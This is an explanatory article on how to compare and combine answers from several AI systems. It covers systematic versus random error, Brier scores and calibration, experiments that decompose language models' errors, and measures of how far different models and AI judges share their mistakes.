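# Comparing and combining AI systems that make systematic errors

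## Systematic error, random error and the use of several AI systems

Anyone with access to several AI systems can ask them all the same question, then compare the answers or merge them into one. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write answers from huge collections of text. Suppose a person asks three of them how likely a parliament is to pass a certain bill before the summer, and gets 60%, 65% and 70%. Because the answers are close together, their average of 65% may seem more trustworthy than any one of the three.

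Whether the person should do so depends on how the systems came to agree. Perhaps one relied mainly on how often such bills pass, another on what the party leaders have said in public, and the third on a count of likely votes. A mistake in one of these methods would probably not have affected the others, so the agreement is evidence. But perhaps all three systems found the same newspaper article, which wrongly reported that a small party had decided to support the bill, and without it each would have answered about 35%. All three answers then contain the same mistake. The person can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, and asking again doesn't help, since the systems are likely to find the same article. It would help to know which sources each system used or, better, how the same systems did on earlier questions whose outcomes are now known.

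### Kinds of error

JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, and says its long-run average is generally assumed to be zero. An AI system's systematic error is the part of its error that recurs when it gets the same or similar questions under the same conditions. Its random error, or noise, is the part that changes when it answers the same question again. Language models are noisy because they usually choose their words partly by chance, and because a repeated web search may return different pages.

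UCAR's *Bias Correction in Ensembles*, a training lesson for weather forecasters, illustrates the difference between systematic and random error with someone who throws 100 baseballs at a target. A flaw in the throw sends the balls high and to the right, while gusts of wind and imperfect balls scatter them. Practice can correct the flaw but not the scatter, which hardly moves the middle of the 100 marks.

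Systematic error can affect all of a system's answers, as when its probabilities are all 5 points too high (an overall bias), or only its answers to one question, such as whether a particular bill will pass (an item-level error). The error of any one answer is the sum of overall bias, item-level error and noise. For a quantity such as next year's wheat harvest, that error is the answer minus the true figure. A probability is harder to check, because the bill either passes or fails, and one outcome cannot show that 65% was too high. Systematic error in probabilities can therefore be detected only over many questions.

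Shared error is error that several systems make on the same questions and in the same direction. The newspaper article caused it in the example, and overlapping training texts or similar training methods could also cause it. Averaging many answers from one system reduces its random error but not its systematic error. Adding other systems helps reduce the part of the systematic error that they don't share, but neither method reduces shared error.

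### The averaging argument

The case for averaging assumes that the judgments are largely unbiased and independent of one another, conditions that *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) connects with a 1907 work by Francis Galton. If N answers to a question have independent errors centred on zero, each with typical size σ and so variance σ², the variances add and the sum of the errors has variance Nσ². The error of the mean is that sum divided by N, so its variance is Nσ²/N² = σ²/N and its typical size is σ/√N. Averaging four answers therefore halves the typical error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

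Systematic errors do not centre on zero, so averaging cannot remove them. If answers are on average 6 points too high and scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 8 points, a single answer has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 points, the square root of 6² + 8². The mean of four answers has a typical error of 7.2 points and the mean of a hundred about 6.05, and no number of answers brings it below 6. Nutrition researchers have the same problem with food diaries, because someone who leaves out snacks every day does not get a more accurate record by keeping the diary for a month. According to *Types of Measurement Error*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, repeat measures cannot reduce this kind of error, and researchers need an unbiased reference measure, such as a biological marker of what a person has eaten.

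The other premise is that the systems err independently, and shared error violates it. In the example, the error could instead be 6 points upward on some questions and 6 points downward on others, with every system erring in the same direction on any one question. No system would then have an overall bias, but the arithmetic would give the same floor of 6 points, because all the systems would make the same error on each question. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this as a loss of information. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones (their effective number), and that the upper bounds on its precision tend to be remarkably low.

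If the premise behind averaging is false, averaging helps less, but it may still help. *When is a crowd wise?* proves that some weighting of the members always gives a smaller expected squared error than a member drawn at random. A randomly drawn member is a modest standard of comparison for anyone who already knows which member is best.

### Scores, calibration and log-odds

All of this assumes that someone can measure the errors, which requires knowing the ground truth, either the outcome of the event or a verified answer.

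The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no events they are always double the modern ones, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows.

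Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or exaggerate, and his score has that property. Lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a probability of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. Forecasting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises the expected score to 0.25, and forecasting 1 raises it to 0.30.

Brier scores are hard to interpret because their units are squared probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds therefore take the square root of the score, subtract it from 1 and present the result as a percentage. This Brier Index, now the main measure on the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, turns a Brier score of 0.086 into 70.6%. They add that the index still rewards honest forecasts, but a reader's comment under their post gives a fair reason to doubt this.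 On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards a forecaster for rounding 70% up to 100%.

The Brier score can measure how much averaging helped in the example of the parliamentary bill. If the bill passes, the three answers score 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.09, an average of about 0.124, and the pooled answer of 65% scores 0.1225. The pooled answer never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, however much the systems' errors have in common. But the gain equals the variance of the answers, which here is less than 0.002. When systems agree this closely, averaging improves the score very little, whether they are right or wrong.

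Calibration is a narrower property than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. This adjustment is now called recalibration.

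Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a smaller example of Brier's, it rained on 3 of 10 days. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts, which separated wet days from dry ones fairly well, scored better, at 0.095.

Researchers often average and correct probabilities as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages. On this scale 50% is 0, 60% is 0.41, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60, while 40%, 10% and 1% are −0.41, −2.20 and −4.60. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a longer step than going from 50% to 60%. The choice of scale matters when answers differ widely. For example, the plain average of 60% and 99% is 79.5%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 92%.

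The scale also makes evidence easier to combine, since independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. For 60%, 65% and 70%, the log-odds are 0.41, 0.62 and 0.85. Suppose the bill's chances stood at 50% before anyone looked into it, and each system then correctly weighed an independent piece of evidence. The right conclusion is the sum, 1.87, or 87%. If all three weighed the same evidence, the answer stays near 65%. If that evidence was the mistaken article, both 87% and 65% are too high. The person with the three answers cannot tell which case applies without knowing how much the systems' evidence and errors overlap.

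Many questions put to AI systems, such as which of two contract summaries is better, have no later outcome to check the answer against. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers use AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' answers. These judges have both systematic error and noise, and low noise is little evidence of low systematic error. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be as biased as a judge can be.

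### Comparing and combining

Comparing AI systems means finding out which is better and at what, while combining them means settling on one answer to act on. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both start with several answers to the same question, but different errors affect them. If every system on a test overestimates by the same 5 points, their ranking hardly changes, but their pooled answer is still 5 points too high. A judge that favors long answers can distort a ranking, but it doesn't affect a pooled answer if it has no part in the pooling.

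The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes routers, which predict from the question which model will do best and send the question to that model. Other methods in the survey collect complete answers from several models and merge them. A router in effect compares the models again for every question, but if it picks only one model, there is nothing to average, so that model's random and systematic errors both remain in the answer.

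A ranking by accuracy is also a poor guide to which systems belong in a pool. Suppose a pool contains system A, whose estimates have a typical error of 11 points, and has room for one more system. System B is the most accurate available, with a typical error of 10, but its errors closely follow A's (a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always move together). System C has a typical error of 14, unrelated to A's. None of the three has an overall bias. The average of A and B has a typical error of 10.2 points, slightly worse than B alone. The average of A and C has a typical error of 8.9, better than any of the three systems alone, so C is the right one to add even though it is the least accurate.

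The most accurate models do not always make the best pool, because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, recommends looking for pool members whose errors do this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if the errors were independent, the optimal choice would simply be the most accurate models. In the model of *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, but the type whose members' errors are least correlated should dominate a large one. This is consistent with how averaging works, since a larger group reduces the effect of the forecasters' separate errors but not of the errors they share.

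A system that differs from the others must still be reasonably good. If C's typical error had been 25 points, averaging it equally with A would have given a typical error of 13.7, which is worse than A's alone.

Ordinary users now face this problem in products they use. Model Council, a mode in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, puts one question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic, then shows both reports with a summary of where they agree and diverge. Microsoft promises on its help page that users can choose with "higher confidence". How much more confident they should be depends on how many errors the two models share, and users can't learn that number from the summary.

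Forecasting teams routinely combine answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners among forecasting bots in fall 2025 aggregated several forecasts. These teams have a great advantage because they eventually learn whether the event happened and can then check their systems' forecasts for errors.

Laboratories that grade models with other models often lack that check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, covers code-based, model-based and human graders, and lists consensus among several AI judges as one method. It also states that model-based graders need calibration against human graders. Human verdicts are then used to check the AI judges, as the biological marker is used to check the food diary, but this check will miss any error that the people and the AI judges share.

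## Separating one system's systematic error from its noise

To separate a system's systematic error from its noise, one needs to ask it questions with known answers, several times each. The average of its answers to one question, minus the true figure, is its systematic error on that question. The scatter around the average is its noise.

### Three parts of an error

In symbols, the error of one answer is

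e = μ + c + u,

where μ is the overall bias, c the item-level error and u the noise. Over all the questions c averages zero, because μ already contains their common part, and over many answers to one question u averages zero.

Suppose the true value is 1 million, and a system asked for it hundreds of times gives answers that centre on 20 million. Researchers measure errors in orders of magnitude when answers can be wrong by factors of ten or a thousand. An answer 10 times too high has an error of 1, one 100 times too high has an error of 2, and 20 million has an error of 1.3. If the system's estimates are typically double the truth across all questions, μ is 0.3, and the remaining 1.0 is c, the systematic error specific to this question. An answer of 40 million then has noise of +0.3, and an answer of 10 million has noise of −0.3.

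If the system answers 10, 20 and 40 million, the median and the average on the logarithmic scale are both 20 million. The noise has cancelled, but the result is still 20 times too high. Adding the same amount to every answer adds that amount to the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme answers). Every answer to the question contains μ + c, so for any rule g with this property, the error of the combined answer is μ + c + g(u₁, …, u_N), and the rule affects only the noise term.

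The gain from repetition therefore depends on how large the noise is. Let A be the variance of c over the questions, and B the average variance of u on a single question. The expected squared error of one answer is μ² + A + B, and that of the mean of N answers is μ² + A + B/N. Repetition cannot remove the share ρ = A/(A + B) of the variance. The effective number of answers is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is how many independent answers would have a mean with the same variance as the mean of the N answers. For ρ = 0.906 and N = 30, it is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30/27.27 = 1.10. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so even for a million answers it would be about 1.10.

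A low ρ does not by itself mean that a system is good. If a system becomes more erratic, B grows and ρ falls, but its item-level errors may be as large as before.

### An experiment with Fermi questions

The value 0.906 comes from an experiment in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Each model answered each question about 350 times without seeing any other answer. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12–34% of the questions and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63%.

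The median model had a ρ of 0.906. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged groups of thirty answers from the same model, the error fell by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. For comparison, they gave each answer's error a random sign, which kept the size of the error but centred the answers on the truth. Averaging thirty of these answers would have cut the error by 74–79%.

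The 1.7% is small even for such a high ρ, which would allow a 9% cut in the variance. One reason is that the experiment scored absolute errors, capped at 5 orders of magnitude. Ignoring the cap, if all thirty answers to a question are too high, the error of their average equals the average of their errors, so averaging gains nothing by this measure. It helps only on questions where the answers fall on both sides of the truth.

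The thirty answers failed because they were centered on the wrong value, not because they lacked independence in the ordinary sense. Once the researchers subtracted the average error for the question and the run, the remaining errors of two teammates were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032.

On average, all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, as if their estimates were pulled toward a middle value of roughly a million (10⁶). But this compression explained only a median 17% of the item-level variance. Most of the error was specific to the question, and different models often erred in the same direction on the same question.

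A mistake in the answer key would look just like an item-level error, because every answer would miss the key by about the same amount. This benchmark contains such mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), an earlier study of the same questions, mentions a reference answer of 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors. But errors in the key account for little of the result. On 144 of the 529 questions, the median estimate of ten models was more than a factor of 1,000 from the key. Leaving out all 144 lowered item-level bias's share of the squared error only from 87% to 82%, even though it must also have removed questions on which the key was right and the models were badly wrong.

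### Attempts to reduce the item-level error

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models debate. Five copies of a model formed a team, and each copy saw its teammates' answers and could revise its own over two further rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on half or more of the questions. The standard deviation of the item-level error was 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after the debate. The final team answers had 2.1% less error than a single answer, but each required generating fifteen answers instead of one.

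Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's gained at least as much, although their answers spread further apart. The small gain probably came from having another try, and the agreement probably came from seeing the others' answers. A user who sees five copies converge on one number learns almost nothing about whether it is right. In 22.5% of these teams, a software fault showed some copies a misread version of a teammate's number, but excluding those teams did not change the result. The fault did more damage to the debates between different models, and the researchers draw no conclusion from those debates.

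Making the answers more varied did not help much either. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. In four models, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers but changed team error by at most about 1%. Using a calculator for the multiplication made the estimates worse by about half an order of magnitude, because the models had chosen the wrong factors to multiply. The most promising prompt change gave each team member a different estimation method. It reduced team error by 4.6% and item-level variance by 10%, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tested.

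Mixing different models reduced error more. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of those models' single-model teams. But it was not clearly better than the best of those single-model teams, and none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made only of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. The result was more favourable in Fortuna and Bertalanič's earlier study, where a pool of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had an error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, against 1.80 for the best of the five alone. That pool had no member as far ahead of the rest as gpt-oss-20b, and the study capped errors at 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

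The researchers then used the known answers to correct the estimates. They fitted a straight line from a model's average estimate to the true value, both on a logarithmic scale, using nine tenths of the questions, and applied it to the remaining tenth. Teams of thirty had a median 4.3% less error than a single uncorrected answer with this correction, and 1.5% less without it. All of the improvement came from removing the overall bias, while the item-level variance rose by a median of only 0.5%.

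A correction of this kind cannot do more, because it depends only on the estimate. Suppose a model answers 20 million to two questions whose true values are 1 million and 400 million. The correction must move both answers to the same new number, so reducing the error on one question increases the error on the other by the same amount. To tell the two questions apart, it would need information about the questions themselves.

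All of these results come from fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that offered it, and they tested no leading commercial model. There is some reason to expect different results from models that reason. On mathematics and knowledge questions in the earlier study, two models that reasoned before answering had an average ρ of 0.66, against 0.81 for the others. Using a vote among thirty answers instead of a single answer raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points, while the other models' accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points.

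Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked one of the two, gpt-oss-20b, to estimate the number of objects in various containers, and on this task its ρ was only 0.194. At that ρ, thirty answers were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and averaging them cut the error by 21.7%. The figures are rough because there were only 15 such questions, but they show that a ρ measured on one kind of question is a poor guide to the ρ on another.

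### Bias, information and noise in probability forecasts

Probabilities are harder to divide up in this way, partly because a single outcome reveals so little. Variation between a forecaster's probabilities is also not necessarily a fault, because a good forecaster should give high probabilities to some events and low ones to others. The BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides forecasters' performance into three parts, which are bias, information and noise.

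In one example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should always answer 25%. One who has seen the first toss should answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, and this variation is information. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and also answers 50% or 0%. This variation has no connection with the outcome, so it is noise. A forecaster who has seen neither toss but believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time always answers 36% instead of 25%, and this constant error is bias.

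For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine that all the relevant evidence adds up to a hidden quantity Z\*, which is normally distributed with variance 1, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. The three parts are then

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

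Information runs from 0, when the reading has nothing to do with the outcome, to 1. The forecaster turns the reading into a probability, Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them. It can't estimate bias, information and noise from a single forecast, but over many events it can estimate all three and how much each contributes to a difference in Brier score.

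"Noise" has a broader meaning in the BIN model than in e = μ + c + u. An AI system that misreads a news article the same way every time makes an item-level error. In the BIN model, such misreadings are noise if they raise the system's probabilities on some questions and lower them on others, with no connection to the outcomes. Asking the same system again will not remove this part of the noise, but asking other forecasters may, if they misread different things.

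Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people forecast geopolitical events. Training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. The training warned people about common biases, but the estimated bias toward expecting change was 0.46 for individuals without it and 0.45 for those with it. A companion paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simply averaging forecasts also worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

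Two of the model's developers took part in an August 2026 study that applied it to AI, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b on 7,076 questions about news events and tested them on 965 others. They rewarded each copy using a different one of five scoring rules, all of which favour honest probabilities. Before this training, GPT-OSS-120b had a Brier score of 0.186. Training on the Brier score lowered this to 0.1648, and training on the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) lowered it to 0.1653.

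These two copies were almost equally accurate, but training had changed their errors in different ways. Lower bias accounted for the largest improvement in both, about 6% of the untrained model's score. The Brier-trained copy gained another 3.7% from information and only 0.4% from lower noise, while the log-trained copy gained 1.3% from information and 2.6% from lower noise. When Turtel and colleagues trained each version three times, the small difference in Brier score changed sign, but the Brier-trained version still gained more from information and the log-trained version more from lower noise.

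Asking a model several times helps less when its answers contain less noise. Taking the median of five answers reduced the Brier score by 3.9% for the untrained model, 2.3% for the Brier-trained copy and 1.6% for the log-trained copy, which had the least noise left. By comparison, training improved the untrained model by about 11%. Lower bias contributed most to the improvement under all five rules, unlike in the human tournament. With only one base model, though, this may reflect how biased that model was to begin with.

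### Errors that disappear when the prompt changes

Systematic error is the part of a system's error that recurs under the same conditions, so separating it from noise depends on which conditions are held fixed. Suppose a system gives the same wrong answer to a question a hundred times, then answers correctly when the question is reworded. If the exact wording is one of the fixed conditions, the error was systematic. If the conditions allow any reasonable wording, the error was partly noise, and repeating one wording a hundred times could not have revealed it.

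The Fermi experiment contains a real case of this, because Fortuna and Bertalanič revised their prompts partway through. The overall bias of one small model, smollm3-3b, fell from +1.28 orders of magnitude (about 19 times too high) under the original prompts to +0.69 (about 5 times too high) under the revised ones. Teammates running another model, qwen3-8b, appeared to have strongly correlated noise (0.65) when the researchers measured it against the average over both sets of prompts, but the correlation vanished when they used the average for the same run. Still, differences between runs made up at most 11% of the error variance in any model, so most of the item-level error persisted after this rewording.

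Prompts can matter more on other tests. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), 15 models answered 2,365 multiple-choice science questions under 32 versions of the prompt, which differed in wording, option order and number of worked examples. For every model, question difficulty measured under a single version had a reliability of at most 0.65, so at least 35% of the apparent differences in difficulty did not carry over to other versions. The average over all 32 versions had a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

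It can therefore help to vary the wording of a question when asking a system the same thing repeatedly. Suppose 60% of a system's error variance persists under every wording, 20% depends on the combination of question and wording, and 20% changes with every answer. With a single wording, ρ is 0.8 and thirty answers are equivalent to 1.24 independent ones. With a new wording each time, ρ is 0.6 and they are equivalent to 1.63. The gain is modest because most of the error in this example doesn't depend on the wording.

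"The same question" can also be defined narrowly, as a single task, or broadly, as a family of similar tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The two figures would have been nearly equal if the failures had all fallen on the same few families, so the failures must have been spread over many families.

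A model that always miscounts the mugs in one picture, but never in its three variants, has an item-level error on that picture. If we treat the four pictures as one task, the same failure counts as noise. The 14% is probably higher than it would be for easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a task that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

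An error is systematic only relative to stated conditions, which include the exact question, the prompt and the model version. Developers often replace versions, and even a minor change in training can alter the errors. Turtel and colleagues trained their log-score model three times with the same data and reward, changing only the random seed. The three models' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3.4, 3.1 and 6.3 percentage points. A correction fitted to the first model would have suited the second better than the third.

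## Measuring how far different AI systems share their errors

When repeating a question to one system stops helping, the obvious next step is to ask another system. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi experiment, the errors of single answers from two different models had an average correlation of 0.59, so a second model helped, but much less than one with independent errors would have.

Researchers measure shared error in three main ways. The same two models can look very similar by one measure and hardly similar by another, mostly because each measure makes a different assumption about how independent models would behave.

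### Identical wrong answers

The simplest measure applies to multiple-choice questions:

agreement when both err = (questions on which both models choose the same wrong option) / (questions on which both models are wrong)

If two models both miss the same 200 questions and choose the same wrong option on 120 of them, the measure is 0.6. It ignores questions that either model answered correctly, so two good models don't get a high score merely because both are usually right.

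*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly with data from two leaderboards, which publish many models' results on the same test. On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

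More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. A regression predicts 60% agreement between two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

The weakness of this measure is that its chance rate assumes models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. Suppose that, of the models that miss a question, 70% choose one wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two. Two independent models that both miss it will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535, rather than the assumed 0.33. Some of the 60% agreement on HELM must come from such questions, but the average alone can't show how much.

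Shuffling the data does not solve this problem. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both erred on a question about images, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. The rate was 26–27% after a shuffle, which meant that the two models' answers to the same question were no longer paired. The shuffle accounts for a general preference, such as one for option A, but not for a wrong option that is tempting on one particular question.

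Tieman and Markou (2026) used a better baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. The pairs still gave identical wrong answers more often than expected, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, the baseline assumes each model is equally likely to err on every question, so the excess could arise because some questions are hard for every model.

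Identical errors are especially harmful when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same error, and marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer was wrong. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the judge's own company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

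The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. The higher figure isn't necessarily a sign of error, because the firms were all filling the same job and some applicants were probably unsuitable for it. In another simulation, firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models were more alike than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

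### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

A second measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call their version CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

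Models often give a probability for each option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities, averaged over the questions. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, κ is (0.79 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.39. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than the formula expects, and 1 means complete agreement.

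Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests. Nine models that served as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

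Like the first measure, CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. It also assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose two models know the answers to the easy half of a yes-or-no test and guess independently on the hard half. They agree on all the easy questions and half of the hard ones, or 75% of the test. Each is 75% accurate, so the expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and κ is 0.33. The models look similar even though their errors come from independent guesses. CAPA can also miss similarity, because two identical models that assigned 50% probability to each option on every question would have a κ of 0.

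Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not significantly explain the trend. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that conclusion. It reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty and so predicts that AI systems will fail together on hard questions and choose tempting wrong options. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of systems agreed slightly less than predicted.

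This does not prove that the models were independent, because the questions' difficulties were estimated from the same models' answers. If models from one company all miss a question because of the same flaw in their training, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

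Whether a measure of shared errors should subtract the effect of question difficulty depends on what the measure is for. A pooled answer is just as wrong when all the models found the question hard as when similar training misled them, so a measure used to predict how much pooling will help should not subtract that effect. A measure of whether two developers' models have become alike should subtract it, and the result will depend on which other models are in the comparison.

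### The correlation of signed errors

For probabilities and numerical estimates, researchers usually correlate signed errors. A model's error on a question is e = p − o, its probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The measure for two models is the ordinary correlation over all questions,

r = cov(e₁, e₂) / (SD(e₁) × SD(e₂)).

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The outcomes were already known, so the models could have learned some of them in training. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right, and the average correlation was 0.78.

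All three models also gave "yes" too much probability. Their average errors were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. A chance excess of "no" outcomes would raise all three averages together, but typically by only about 0.01 with 568 separate questions. The correlation does not reflect this shared bias because its formula first subtracts each model's average error.

Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one, and puts the effective number of models at about 1.3. For three models, the usual formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. The value 1.3 is 1/0.77, the limit for an unlimited number of such models.

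A more serious problem is that errors in probability forecasts can correlate strongly even when the forecasters have no mistake in common. Let q be the true probability of an event, given everything that anyone could have known in advance. Then

e = (p − q) − (o − q).

The first part is the forecaster's avoidable error. The second is the surprise in the outcome, which is the same for everyone who forecasts the event. If the surprise is unrelated to the avoidable errors, it adds the average of q(1 − q) to the covariance of any two forecasters' errors.

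Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and each forecaster adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, so the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. By the usual formula, three such forecasters have an effective number of 1.03. Yet averaging their forecasts removes two thirds of the noise variance, because their noise is independent.

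Spiro's 0.77 therefore does not mean that the models share 77% of their avoidable error. We can roughly estimate how much they share by using the Metaculus community's forecasts on the same questions. The community's Brier score was 0.084, while the models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. If the community's forecasts were the true probabilities, surprises would account for 0.084 of the average covariance between the models' errors, which was about 0.125. Removing them leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5. If the community also made avoidable errors, surprises would account for less of the covariance, and the true correlation would be higher. Part of the correlation may come from information that all the models lacked, because they saw only a question's title and background, while Metaculus forecasters could follow the news.

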